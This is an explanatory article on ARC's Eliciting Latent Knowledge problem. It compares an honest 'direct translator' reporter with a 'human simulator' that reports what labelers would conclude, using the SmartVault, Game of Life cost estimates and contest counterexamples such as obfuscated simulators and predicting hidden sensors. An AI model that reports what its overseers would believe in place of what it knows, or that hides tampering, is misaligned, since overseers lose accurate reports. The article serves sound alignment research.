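# How costly is it for an AI reporter to simulate its human labelers?

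## What are the predictor, the reporter and the human simulator?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it knows, including facts they cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it arises because an AI system may come to understand a situation better than the people who built it. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried most that the system might learn to work out what people would conclude and give that as its answer. The amount of computation this takes matters because, when two solutions fit the training data equally well, training may settle on the one that needs less.

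### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a toy example, a building called the SmartVault that is designed to protect a diamond. It has far too many sensors and actuators (moving parts that a computer can operate) for the owner to run by hand against a skilled robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but leaves the actuators to an AI system.

The core of that system is the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many candidate sequences. People judge samples of the forecast footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the vault carries out the sequence whose forecast that model scores highest. People don't have to understand the actions, because they can check whether the forecast footage shows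 the diamond on its pedestal.

But some sequences of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the theft. The search ranks actions by the footage, so these would look as good as a successful defense. The owner could install more cameras, but ARC did not want to depend on that, because a clever enough plan may fool all of them and the owner would end up in an arms race against their own security system.

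Still, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. It correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond, and the camera will show one because somebody has doctored the feed. Saying that the predictor "knows" a fact means little more here than that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and makes its predictions better. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition and restrict themselves to cases clear enough not to need one. The predictor's latent state is its internal representation of what is happening in a given case.

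A second component, the reporter, reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still there?" It shares the predictor's computation until the predictor has figured out the situation, then branches off. The reporter is trained on answers from people called labelers. They can label only what they understand, so ARC imagines a training set in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. ARC hopes that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these easy cases will keep doing so when the plans are too sophisticated for any labeler to follow.

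### Two Bayes nets

Saying what a reporter might learn requires some picture of how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net, which is a set of variables (the nodes) with arrows showing which depend directly on which. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The product of these probabilities over all the nodes is the probability of one complete state of the world.

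Inference means working out the probable values of the nodes nobody has observed from those somebody has. Take a tiny net with invented numbers. The diamond is on the pedestal with probability 90%. Independently of that, somebody has doctored the camera with probability 1%, in which case it shows a diamond whatever happens. The footage now shows a diamond. The simplest method of inference lists every possible world, strikes out those that contradict the footage, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%:

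| Diamond there? | Camera doctored? | Probability before | Fits the footage? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 89.1% | Yes | 98.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9% | Yes | 1.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.1% | Yes | 0.1% |
| No | No | 9.9% | No | 0% |

Anyone reasoning with this net assigns a 99.9% probability to the diamond being there. The method is simple to state but soon becomes impractical, since forty yes-or-no variables already make more than a trillion worlds. Sampling a random world from a Bayes net is easy, because one can start at the top and follow the arrows down, but reasoning back from an observation to its likely causes can be very hard, so realistic systems would have to approximate.

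In the example, the predictor and the labelers each have such a net. The predictor's net has nodes for the early footage, the actions, the later footage and everything in between, possibly down to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The nodes in the labelers' net are human concepts like "robber", "camera" and "diamond". When the labelers label a case, they see the actions and both stretches of footage, infer what happened, and answer from the nodes the question is about.

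The predictor's net and the labelers' net may divide up the world differently. For example, the labelers may have a single node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

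Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real predictor is just a Bayes net. They consider one anyway because they want a training method that works in the worst case, whatever kind of predictor training produces. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is possible, so a method that fails on it has failed. For the same reason, ARC does not need the human simulator to take less computation than an honest reporter for every predictor, or even for most of them. A method fails if there is one plausible predictor for which training would find the simulator.

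### Two ways to answer

The reporter that ARC wants is the direct translator. It works like this:

1. It takes the probabilities that the predictor has already worked out for the nodes of its own net.
2. It converts them into values for the labelers' nodes. For the diamond's location, it can go through the points in space, find the one with the diamond, and check whether that point lies in the vault, in somebody's bag or abroad.
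3. It answers the question from those nodes, as a labeler would.

Christiano and colleagues have no general method for the conversion in step 2, and no proof that a suitable one always exists. They assume only that there is a right way to do it in clear cases, such as a missing diamond.

The reporter that they fear is the human simulator, which takes another route to the labelers' nodes:

1. It recovers from the predictor what a labeler would see, namely the actions and the footage before and after. This step is observation extraction.
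2. It runs inference in the labelers' net, starting from those observations alone.
3. It answers the question from the resulting values.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later post about the problem, explains that the human simulator reasons its way to answers much as people do and does not aim to please its audience, although its name can suggest otherwise.

In an ordinary case, a robber tries the door, the vault keeps it shut, and the robber leaves. In the predictor's net, the diamond is at a point on the pedestal. The direct translator finds it there, sets the labelers' node to "inside the SmartVault" and answers yes. The human simulator extracts the footage, which shows a diamond on a pedestal. It infers with near certainty that the diamond is there and also answers yes.

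On another evening the actions include reading one location in the vault's computer memory over and over. Christiano and colleagues mention that this could corrupt the neighboring memory and so begin an attack on the camera, by a mechanism that labelers do not understand. Suppose this happens, the camera freezes on an old picture, and a robber walks out with the diamond. The predictor's net now represents the pedestal as empty and the diamond as in a bag down the street. The direct translator converts this to "inside a robber's pack" and answers no. The human simulator extracts only what a labeler could have seen, which is the footage of a diamond on a pedestal and the list of actions, including the memory reads. In the labelers' net no arrow runs from the memory reads to the camera, so inference gives the same result as in the table, 99.9%, and the simulator answers yes.

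### Why the labels do not decide between them

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Wrong labels favor the human simulator because it reproduces the labelers' mistakes, while each mistake raises the direct translator's loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, partly because they see several promising ways to reduce them, and ask what happens when every label is correct.

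In that case the two reporters have the same loss. The direct translator is right because the predictor understood the situation, and the human simulator is right because, as *ELK Proposal*, a response to the report, puts it, the simulator reproduces the process that made the labels. Adding examples of obvious tampering to the training set does not distinguish them. If a robber tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and the edges of the paper show, the labelers will say that the camera is not showing the room, and both reporters will agree. The reporters would give different answers about the memory attack, but a labeler who relied on the footage and the actions would get that case wrong, so it cannot be among the correctly labeled examples.

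Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, and a training method that doesn't distinguish among systems that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's verdicts on whether code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is accurate, the AI may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of judging the code itself. This becomes apparent only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch.

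That theorem depends on training being indifferent among solutions that fit the data. Real training methods favor some of these solutions over others, and without such preferences hardly anything would generalize. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". It fits every label collected before 2022, yet they expect ordinary training to avoid it. The exception is an extra rule to store, and it does not improve the fit to those labels. The human simulator is a more serious rival because it has no such useless part. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their setting requires no translation and the question of its relative difficulty does not arise.

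Christiano drew much the same contrast in a series of blog posts earlier in 2021. He called honest answering the intended policy, and he called giving whatever answers earn a low loss the instrumental policy. The instrumental policy is somewhat broader than the human simulator, because predicting what the labelers would say is only one way to earn a low loss. The December report, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, introduced the Bayes nets and the newer names. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses "direct translator" and "human simulator" in ARC's sense, while Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

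### Three meanings of "cheap"

If the labels leave a tie, something else has to break it. One can do this deliberately with a regularizer, a penalty added to the loss, so that training minimizes

answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. With the answer loss equal for both reporters, the one with the smaller penalty wins. Which one that is depends on what the penalty measures, and people who call a reporter "simple" or "cheap" can mean different things.

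**Description length**, which ARC's report calls "complexity", is the number of bits or parameters needed to specify the reporter. The report's sample code roughly approximates it by summing the squares of the reporter's parameters.

**Computation time** is how many steps the reporter needs to answer one question. The sample code measures the time from question to answer. A reporter can do well on one of these measures and terribly on the other. Inference by listing every possible world takes a few lines to describe but might not finish in the lifetime of the universe. A table with the answer to every question that could arise would be quick to consult but impossibly long to write down.

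**Ease of finding** is how readily gradient descent arrives at the reporter. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. It can miss solutions that are both short and fast. One example is the rule "say yes if an odd number of these fifty switches are on", where the fifty are hidden among thousands. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding this rule because getting some of the fifty right brings no improvement until nearly all of them are right. ARC's penalties deal with description length and computation time. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find without these penalties.

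They argued that once the predictor is large enough, the human simulator can have a shorter description than the direct translator and take less time to compute. The objection is that this argument undercounts the work the simulator has to do. Recovering what a labeler would see from an alien latent state may itself require translation, and working out what the labeler would conclude may take a lot of inference. If this work grows with the predictor, the simulator's supposed advantage could shrink or disappear.

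## Why was simulating the labelers thought to be the cheaper way to answer?

When the labels fit the direct translator and the human simulator equally well, the outcome of training may depend on how long a description and how much computation each one needs. Friedl and colleagues leave computation out of their theorem by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty on these requirements that would make training favor the translator. They began by penalizing description length, which at first sight favors the translator.

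The simulator runs inference in the labelers' net, so it has to contain every concept in that net and every link between concepts. Even for a question about a diamond, it needs to represent what labelers believe about robbers, doors, cameras and photographs. The translator doesn't need these beliefs, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and the translator only has to locate the diamond in the latent state.

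Narrowing the reporter's task would give the translator a further advantage. Developers could train a reporter that only locates diamonds, or one that answers a single fixed question. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the labelers' whole model to answer well. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even a limited honest reporter might be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

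### A fixed cost and a growing one

ARC's reply is that this comparison can come out the other way when the predictor is large. The simulator's description has three parts:

simulator ≈ labelers' model + inference procedure + observation extraction

According to Christiano and colleagues, this sum may be large, but it depends only on the labelers' net, so it doesn't grow when developers build a bigger predictor. Labelers have the same concepts, and draw the same conclusions from the same footage, whether the predictor has a thousand nodes or a trillion.

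The translator needs, for each concept in the question, a rule for finding that concept in the latent state. These rules refer to the predictor's nodes, so they may get longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on their length. If there is none, the translator will have a longer description than a simulator of the labelers once the predictor is large enough, even if the translator only answers one narrow category of questions.

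Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that counts the people in a room. The predictor might represent the room as rigid bodies, or at finer levels as molecules, atoms, or fields. With each step down, the predictor's nodes get further from the concept of a person, and the rule that connects the two becomes more complicated. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they expect that other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and people's could have the same effect. They also think the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough that translation might be complex.

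ARC's argument requires the predictor's concepts to become more foreign to the labelers as the predictor gets larger. Otherwise, the rule for recognizing a person hardly gets longer. For example, a predictor that simulates ten rooms instead of one, using the same concepts, has ten times as many nodes, but almost the same rule still works. Christiano and colleagues think it's possible that large language models mostly use human concepts, and also possible that models will become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

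Christiano had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2021 by a different count. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he wrote the two ways of answering as formulas:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here q is the question, ω is the footage, s is a possible history of the world described in human concepts, and s′ is a possible history described in the AI's concepts. P gives the probability people assign to each history, O gives the footage each history would produce, and P′ and O′ are the AI's versions. The map c turns the AI's histories into human ones, and Answer gives the reply. HumanAnswer corresponds to the human simulator and IntendedAnswer to the direct translator.

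Christiano thought both policies needed both world models, so only the honest policy needed c as well. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, gives the same reason. An AI system has to learn how the world works to make predictions, and the human model to understand the questions. Once it has both, answering by way of the observations takes very few additional bits.

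This version of the argument does not require a huge predictor, but it assumes a lot in the simulator's favor. To understand a question about a diamond, a system needs the concept of a diamond, but it doesn't obviously need P, which includes everything people believe about how robbers and cameras behave. The ELK report counts all of those beliefs as an added burden on the simulator and still expects simulation to become the easier way to answer eventually, which makes the later argument stronger.

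Christiano also doubted the earlier argument, writing in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that he was "not very confident" that honest answering was more complex. One reason was that the AI's world model and the map c together mostly determine the human world model. A system that already includes c might therefore need fewer bits to describe how people think, and this could save as many bits as it takes to specify c.

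### The comparison in the Game of Life

To make the argument more precise, an appendix to Christiano and colleagues' report replaces the diamond and the camera with John Conway's Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Labelers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block.

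The predictor models the world cell by cell, using the correct rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over trajectories, which are complete histories of the grid. To make a forecast, it discards the trajectories that conflict with the counts so far and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The labelers think in terms of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin (chance per step) |
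|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collision of two objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays put | Active settles (10%) |
| A | 4 | Stays put | Active decays (5%) |
| B | 3 | Goes back and forth | Active decays (3%) |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays (1%) |
| D | 5 | Travels diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it (2%) |
| E | 13 | Travels along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it (0.1%) |

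If a D crosses from one block into the next, the first block's count falls by five and the second's rises by five, so a labeler can infer that a D has passed. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for whatever confuses the labelers.

Every question is about the probability that a certain object is at a certain location at a certain time. The direct translator calls a function named convert_pattern, which returns the exact arrangement of cells that makes up the object. The translator then checks each of the predictor's trajectories for that arrangement at the right place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that contain it.

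The human simulator also goes through the predictor's trajectories. It extracts the block counts from each one and passes them to human_inference, which lists the histories that labelers can imagine, discards those that don't fit the counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The simulator then averages, over the predictor's trajectories, the probability that labelers would give to the object being there.

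The printed code appears to contain a mistake. `human_inference` calls the predictor's prior, but according to the explanation it should use the labelers' prior. The code defines a function for the labelers' prior but never uses it. This matters because a simulator that used the predictor's prior would need more computation as the predictor grew.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* includes a case where the two reporters would disagree. The people in its version of the game distinguish still patterns from "soup", a churning mass of cells. Some soup might regulate its own cell count so that it looks still from the outside. A translator would report soup, but a simulator would report a still pattern.

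#### Description length

For this comparison, ARC assumes that three operations are short to write down: checking a location for a cell pattern, extracting the counts, and checking one of the labelers' histories for an object. The remaining comparison is between the length of the translator's convert_pattern and that of the simulator's human_inference. Most of the length of human_inference comes from the labelers' prior, which covers the properties and behavior of the objects.

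Now suppose that the objects consist of more and more cells. The function convert_pattern has to store each pattern in full, so its length grows linearly with the number of cells. The space needed to describe the labelers' beliefs grows more slowly. If an E had 13,000 cells instead of 13, its entry in the table would need three more digits, while its direction, speed and origin would take no more space. ARC assumes that the length of human_inference grows sublinearly, which means that its length per cell shrinks toward zero. Even if human_inference is much longer at first, convert_pattern is therefore longer once the objects are big enough.

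#### Computation time

The bottlenecks are different for running time. According to ARC, looking up a pattern takes little work, but the translator then has to compare it with the grid cell by cell, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. The simulator spends most of its time determining which of the labelers' histories fit the counts. ARC assumes that people who live among larger objects also observe them more coarsely, so this work grows sublinearly. It also assumes that extraction is quick, because people create observations for their own use. Both reporters loop over the same trajectories, so adding trajectories multiplies both running times and doesn't change which is longer. By this measure too, the translator needs more resources than the simulator once the objects are big enough.

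### Where the costs cross

ARC gives no figures for any of this, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that each of the objects A to E fills a box of n grid cells. The translator spends one bit on every grid cell in the five boxes and 1,000 bits on everything else. The simulator spends 15,000 bits on the labelers' model, 3,000 on the inference procedure and 2,000 on extraction. It also needs about log₂ n bits per object to record its size. The lengths in bits are then:

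translator = 1,000 + 5n

simulator = 20,000 + 5 log₂ n

| Grid cells per object (n) | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 20,033 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 20,050 |
| 3,812 | 20,060 | 20,060 |
| 10,000 | 51,000 | 20,066 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,001,000 | 20,100 |

The translator is shorter until the objects reach 3,812 grid cells, or a box of about 62 by 62. Beyond that size the simulator is shorter, and the gap widens as the objects grow.

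The simulator can become shorter than the translator even if its own length grows with n, as long as the translator's length grows faster. If extraction took n bits instead of 2,000, the crossover would only move to about 4,265 cells. If extraction took 5n bits, as many as the translator's patterns take, the simulator would never become shorter.

The simulator can become faster than the translator at a different size from the one at which it becomes shorter. Suppose that for each trajectory the translator needs n steps and the simulator needs 1,000 × √n, so that they take equal time at n = 1,000,000. For objects between 3,812 and a million cells, the simulator is then shorter but slower, and a penalty would favor it only if it were on length rather than time. ARC's claim that simulation can be both simpler and faster holds only above the larger of the two crossover sizes.

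Nobody knows where these points lie for a real predictor. Christiano and colleagues expect that the messiness of realistic AI systems may delay the trouble. In their caricature, a training method that works on a pure Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a realistic AI system with up to 10¹², because most of those parameters would not belong to a single model in which the system does inference.

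### What the result assumes

The Game of Life comparison depends on four assumptions:

- The simulator can extract observations from the latent state with a short rule and little computation.
- The labelers' model grows more slowly than the number of cells in an object.
- Labelers observe larger objects more coarsely, so that their inference doesn't slow down in proportion.
- The translator has to store every pattern in full and compare it cell by cell.

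The argument depends most on the assumption that the labelers' counts are easy to extract from the predictor's latent state. In the Game of Life a short rule is enough, because the predictor stores the world as a grid and the labelers' blocks are squares on that grid. If the latent state had a less convenient layout, the rule might be long too. Even a short rule can be slow to carry out. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people see an image of 1,000 by 1,000 counts, each covering a square of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells. Computing one image from scratch means visiting 10²⁰ cells, while the translator only has to look at a single location. The simulator avoids this work if the predictor has already computed the counts for its own forecast and the simulator can copy them.

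Christiano recognized in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that the honest policy could be simpler than the simulator if gathering observations were complex enough, in description or in computation. He considered having AI assistants build increasingly ingenious sensors to add this complexity. But he suspected that a simulator could ignore most details of how the sensors worked. He guessed that the sensors would either become impossible to fool or give the honest policy only a modest, constant advantage.

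The assumptions about the labelers also allow for a large constant amount of work. As written, human_inference lists every history that labelers can imagine. This work need not grow with the predictor, but it could be so large that the crossover in computation time lies beyond any predictor people will build. Even a distant crossover matters for ARC's worst-case analysis, but someone about to train a particular system needs to know how distant it is.

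### Can translation grow without limit?

The other half of the argument is that translation gets more complex, but ARC's claim here is weaker than it may sound. The researcher Abram Demski objected that if the correct translation could be arbitrarily complex, ELK would be intractable. Christiano replied that he meant only that the translation's complexity may grow without limit as the predictor grows. It isn't clear, he said, that the translation can be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. The reporter might always have, for example, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity.

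Christiano saw some hope of an upper bound on the translator's complexity: the complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge in question, plus a term that depends only on the human model. If the predictor uses a fact to make better predictions, some part of its computation must already distinguish cases where the fact holds from cases where it doesn't, and the translator only has to connect that part to a human concept.

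The bound wouldn't cover every question people might want to ask. A predictor may represent how a row of dominoes is arranged without working out how they will fall. A reporter asked how they will fall would have to work that out itself, and some follow-up questions could take far more computation.

The bound also wouldn't guarantee that the translator is shorter than the simulator. If translation always takes 0.1% of the predictor's bits and the simulator takes a million bits, the simulator is shorter for any predictor of more than a billion bits. With the bound, training a predictor and an honest reporter together might take only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone, but a regularizer could still select the simulator.

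The Game of Life also shows that such a bound may hold for time but fail for description length. The translator needs less time than the predictor because it reads only some of the cells, while the predictor computes them all. But the rules of the game fit in a few lines, while the pattern of a large object could take millions of bits. Christiano and colleagues use this possibility elsewhere in their report when they consider a predictor with a short description and a huge number of nodes. But they acknowledge that a good predictor also needs information about what the world is likely to look like at the start, and a world with people in it takes many bits to describe. They don't consider the matter completely settled.

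#### Length and time in one number

Demski proposed a measure that combines the two costs. Consider a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits. One bit indicates whether the program can answer the question in this case, and the other gives the answer. Let K be the program's length and T its running time. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer if the program can answer and

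K + log T < L.

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds one to the total, the same as adding one bit to the program. A program of 100 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 110. The measure excludes information that is present but inaccessible, such as the contents of an encrypted book whose owner has no key. It also excludes programs that are right only 95% of the time, because a program must always be right to qualify.

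Demski proposed the sum K + log T to define knowledge, but one can also use it to rank reporters. In the invented example, with objects of 100,000 cells, the translator scores about 501,000 + 17 and the simulator about 20,083 + 18. The simulator takes three times as long, which adds less than two bits to its score. Time affects the ranking only when the differences in running time are astronomical, so on most problems K + log T would give nearly the same ranking as length alone.

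#### A few facts about diamonds

The translator may not have to store its patterns in full. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks and a person who doesn't know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but does know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. Developers could specify a family of possible rules for recognizing diamonds and search it for one that fits these facts. The search would run during training, and only the specification would count toward the reporter's length.

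This could be shorter than the human simulator, which has to include everything people believe about diamonds. A few of those beliefs may be enough to identify the right rule. The rest then follow as predictions, and if they turn out to be correct, that is evidence that the search has found the right rule. If this works, the translator's description no longer has to grow with the number of quarks in a diamond.

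In the Game of Life, the translator could store a description of an E, which has 13 cells and moves along a row or column at speed 2, and search for a pattern that fits. The description would be about as short as the labelers' own. But a box of n grid cells has 2ⁿ possible patterns, and trying them all would add about n to log T. Brute-force search would therefore add as much to Demski's measure as storing the pattern, so the translator needs a better way to search to reduce the total.

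ARC acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that a search for any consistent rule could return the human simulator. The simulator's answers also agree with what people believe about diamonds, since it derives them from those beliefs. To prevent this, the family has to exclude the simulator without taking many bits to specify, and ARC doesn't know whether such a family exists. The idea shows that the translator's length need not grow with the pattern, but it doesn't yet provide a way to train the shorter translator.

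### Counterexamples that depend on cheap simulation

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for training methods that would produce an honest reporter, and it received 197 proposals. For most of them, *ELK prize results* describes a bad reporter that the method might produce instead. Several of these counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation.

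One group of contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. An undetectable theft changes the translator's answer but not the simulator's, so a reward for varied answers should favor the translator. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the latent state as a random seed. It works out which worlds the labelers would consider possible and uses the seed to pick one. Its answers then vary with the latent state without giving any information about the diamond.

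Another idea was to penalize a reporter if it would help a second model predict human behavior, since a human simulator must contain a model of people. The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, with code scrambled so that it gives the same answers but is useless for any other task. A third group suggested hiding parts of the input at random, so that the simulator couldn't determine whether the labelers had seen a decisive clue. The Alignment Research Center answered with a simulator that gives the best answer it can under that uncertainty. The Center conceded that inference from incomplete observations can be harder, but added that any predictor using them has the same difficulty.

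These modified simulators all do something extra, so the results require simulation to be *much* less demanding than translation. In the invented example with objects of 10,000 cells, the translator is about two and a half times as long as the simulator, so an obfuscation that tripled the simulator's length would make the translator shorter. With objects of a million cells, the translator is about 250 times as long, and it would still be much longer if the simulator tripled in length. Since ARC is looking for worst cases, it can choose a predictor big enough to outweigh whatever the modification adds, as long as the gap keeps growing. If extraction or inference grows as fast as translation, a bigger predictor doesn't help.

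The same premise supports ARC's answer to a subtler proposal, which was to train a sequence of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. For the simplest predictor, translation may well take the fewest resources. Each later reporter would need resources only for its differences from the one before. Updating a translator a little at a time might then always take fewer resources than switching to simulation, which would require adding a human model all at once.

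The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire a new way of predicting. For instance, it might start to reason about gliders after reasoning only about cells. The translator would immediately need a new set of rules, even if the predictor relied on the new method very little at first. If translation is much more complex than simulation, it is easier to add a human simulator for the new method than to add those rules.

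Other contestants proposed training on the judgments of better and better evaluators, hoping the reporter would generalize to the truth. Under these proposals, the bad reporter simulates an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but still misses some tampering. In ARC's main counterexamples, simulating such an evaluator is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. ARC allowed that simulating people with extensive AI help might be too slow or too complex, or might even give the right answer to every question, but said that showing this would require a new argument.

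Some of the counterexamples would hold even if simulation took a lot of computation. One contestant, Sam Marks, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, thieves might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, and the footage shows no sign of it. The translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the simulator's change abruptly, so a penalty on sudden changes should favor the translator.

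The Alignment Research Center responded with the example of a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" into one of those sentences barely changes the predictor's latent state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers must change greatly too. This objection doesn't depend on how hard it is to simulate the labelers, so proving that simulation is hard would not save Marks's proposal.

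## Does finding out what the labelers would see already require translation?

ARC assumes that extracting observations takes little compute because people make observations for their own use. But a dial that is easy for a person to read may be hard to find in a latent state that doesn't include the concept of a dial.

In the Game of Life, extraction also takes little work because the simulator can call `extract_obs_ai`, the function the predictor uses to compute the counts. The simulator would lose this advantage if the labelers relied on evidence the predictor doesn't need to compute.

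### Footage the predictor already outputs

Developers train the SmartVault's predictor to output footage, so it must contain a decoder that turns its latent state into pictures, however alien that state is. The simulator can use those pictures, so it doesn't have to locate a robber or a diamond among the predictor's nodes.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) has a small version of this setup. In one of its datasets, short Python programs may remove a Diamond object from a list called a vault, and several print statements then check whether the diamond is still there. One check looks for the word "Diamond" in the printed contents of the list, so a program that replaced the object with that word would pass. A code model learns to predict what the checks will print, and the task is to fine-tune it to classify whether there really is a diamond. A reporter that relied on the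 checks would need no translation, since the model already predicts them. But the classification was easy to learn from labels for the truth, so translation was not hard here either.

Even when the labelers see only footage, extracting what they would see takes just a few bits only if the reporter can call the predictor's decoder. Christiano and colleagues sketch a predictor that summarizes each course of events in a list of numbers, z, from which the decoder produces the later footage. Their reporter receives the question and z. Without access to the decoder, it needs one of its own, whose parameters count toward the length penalty. That second decoder has to map the predictor's way of representing the world to pixels, so it might well grow with the predictor. Training also doesn't guarantee that z preserves the early footage or the actions, both of which the labelers see. In a variant of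 the code, the reporter gets these directly.

Developers could therefore make simulation harder by keeping the footage away from the reporter. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the latent state so that a reporter could still answer questions from it but another model could not reconstruct the footage. The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressor could simulate the labelers before discarding the footage and pass on only what they would conclude. The Center was unsure whether this is computationally feasible, and agreed that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder.

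### Evidence the predictor never outputs

Labelers may know things that the footage doesn't show. One of them may have walked through the vault that morning, read a scale under the pedestal, or remembered that the owner keeps a glass replica. Knowledge of the replica is the same in every case, so it belongs to the labelers' model and adds a fixed number of bits. What a labeler saw in the vault or read on the scale varies from case to case, so the simulator has to recover it from the latent state.

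In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the SmartVault and writes a report as one more sensor. They worry that the vault's AI system will incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. If developers train the predictor to output the text of such reports, extracting a report takes as little computation as extracting footage, and the simulator will treat a forged report as genuine, just as it does doctored footage.

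But suppose the visitor talks to the labelers in person and nobody records the conversation. The simulator has to work out whether anyone went in, where they looked and what was in front of them. If the predictor represents the room as particles, the simulator has to find a person, a pedestal and whatever is on the pedestal. The direct translator needs similar rules to report whether the diamond is there. Unless the predictor already contains a usable model of the visitor, the simulator has to do part of the translator's job before it can simulate the labelers.

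Developers could arrange this deliberately. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and showing their readings to the labelers without asking the predictor to predict them. A simulator that uses only the ordinary footage would then get some labels wrong. ARC worries that training would find a better simulator, which predicts all the sensors and infers what a person would conclude from the full set. This need not take much more computation than predicting one sensor. The AI system might notice the extra sensors, or guess from the developers' past behavior where they put them. If it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can still predict the reading and simulate showing it to the labeler.

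This reply is most convincing for a second camera, since a decoder that can draw the room from one corner may need only small changes to draw it from another. Predicting a seismograph's readings, however, takes a rule that connects the latent state to vibrations in the floor, and the predictor was not trained to output those readings. The reporter would also have to learn the rule from answers to questions about the diamond, because nobody trains it on the readings. Gradient descent might therefore fail to find the rule.

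Sometimes the simulator can make up for missing evidence with more inference. Christiano and colleagues discuss taking labels from the person who operates the vault, who remembers which software flaw they set out to exploit. An onlooker might check three other flaws and conclude that nothing is wrong. The simulator can check the recorded actions against every flaw that a person might have thought of, so it doesn't have to find the operator's memory in the latent state. This inference replaces translation, but it also takes computation.

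### Evidence the simulator has to guess

A predictor usually gives probabilities for many possible futures, so there may be no single film for the simulator to extract. This alone requires no additional translation, because the simulator can average over the futures as it does in the Game of Life, though averaging takes more computation.

Predicting what the labelers would conclude gets harder when their evidence comes from several places. Suppose labelers conclude the diamond is gone only if the camera and the visitor both report an empty pedestal, and each does so with probability 50%. The labelers will say "gone" half the time if the two reports always agree, a quarter of the time if they are independent, and never if they always disagree. The simulator therefore needs to use how the reports are correlated, while the translator needs only the probability that the diamond is gone. If the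 visitor's report isn't part of the predictor's output, the predictor may never have computed that correlation.

Small details in the footage raise a similar problem, because the decoder in ARC's sketch is itself probabilistic and z can leave some of them undetermined. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, z might include the photograph but not whether a sliver of tape shows at the edge of the frame. The translator can report the photograph either way, but the simulator apparently has to estimate whether a labeler would have seen the tape.

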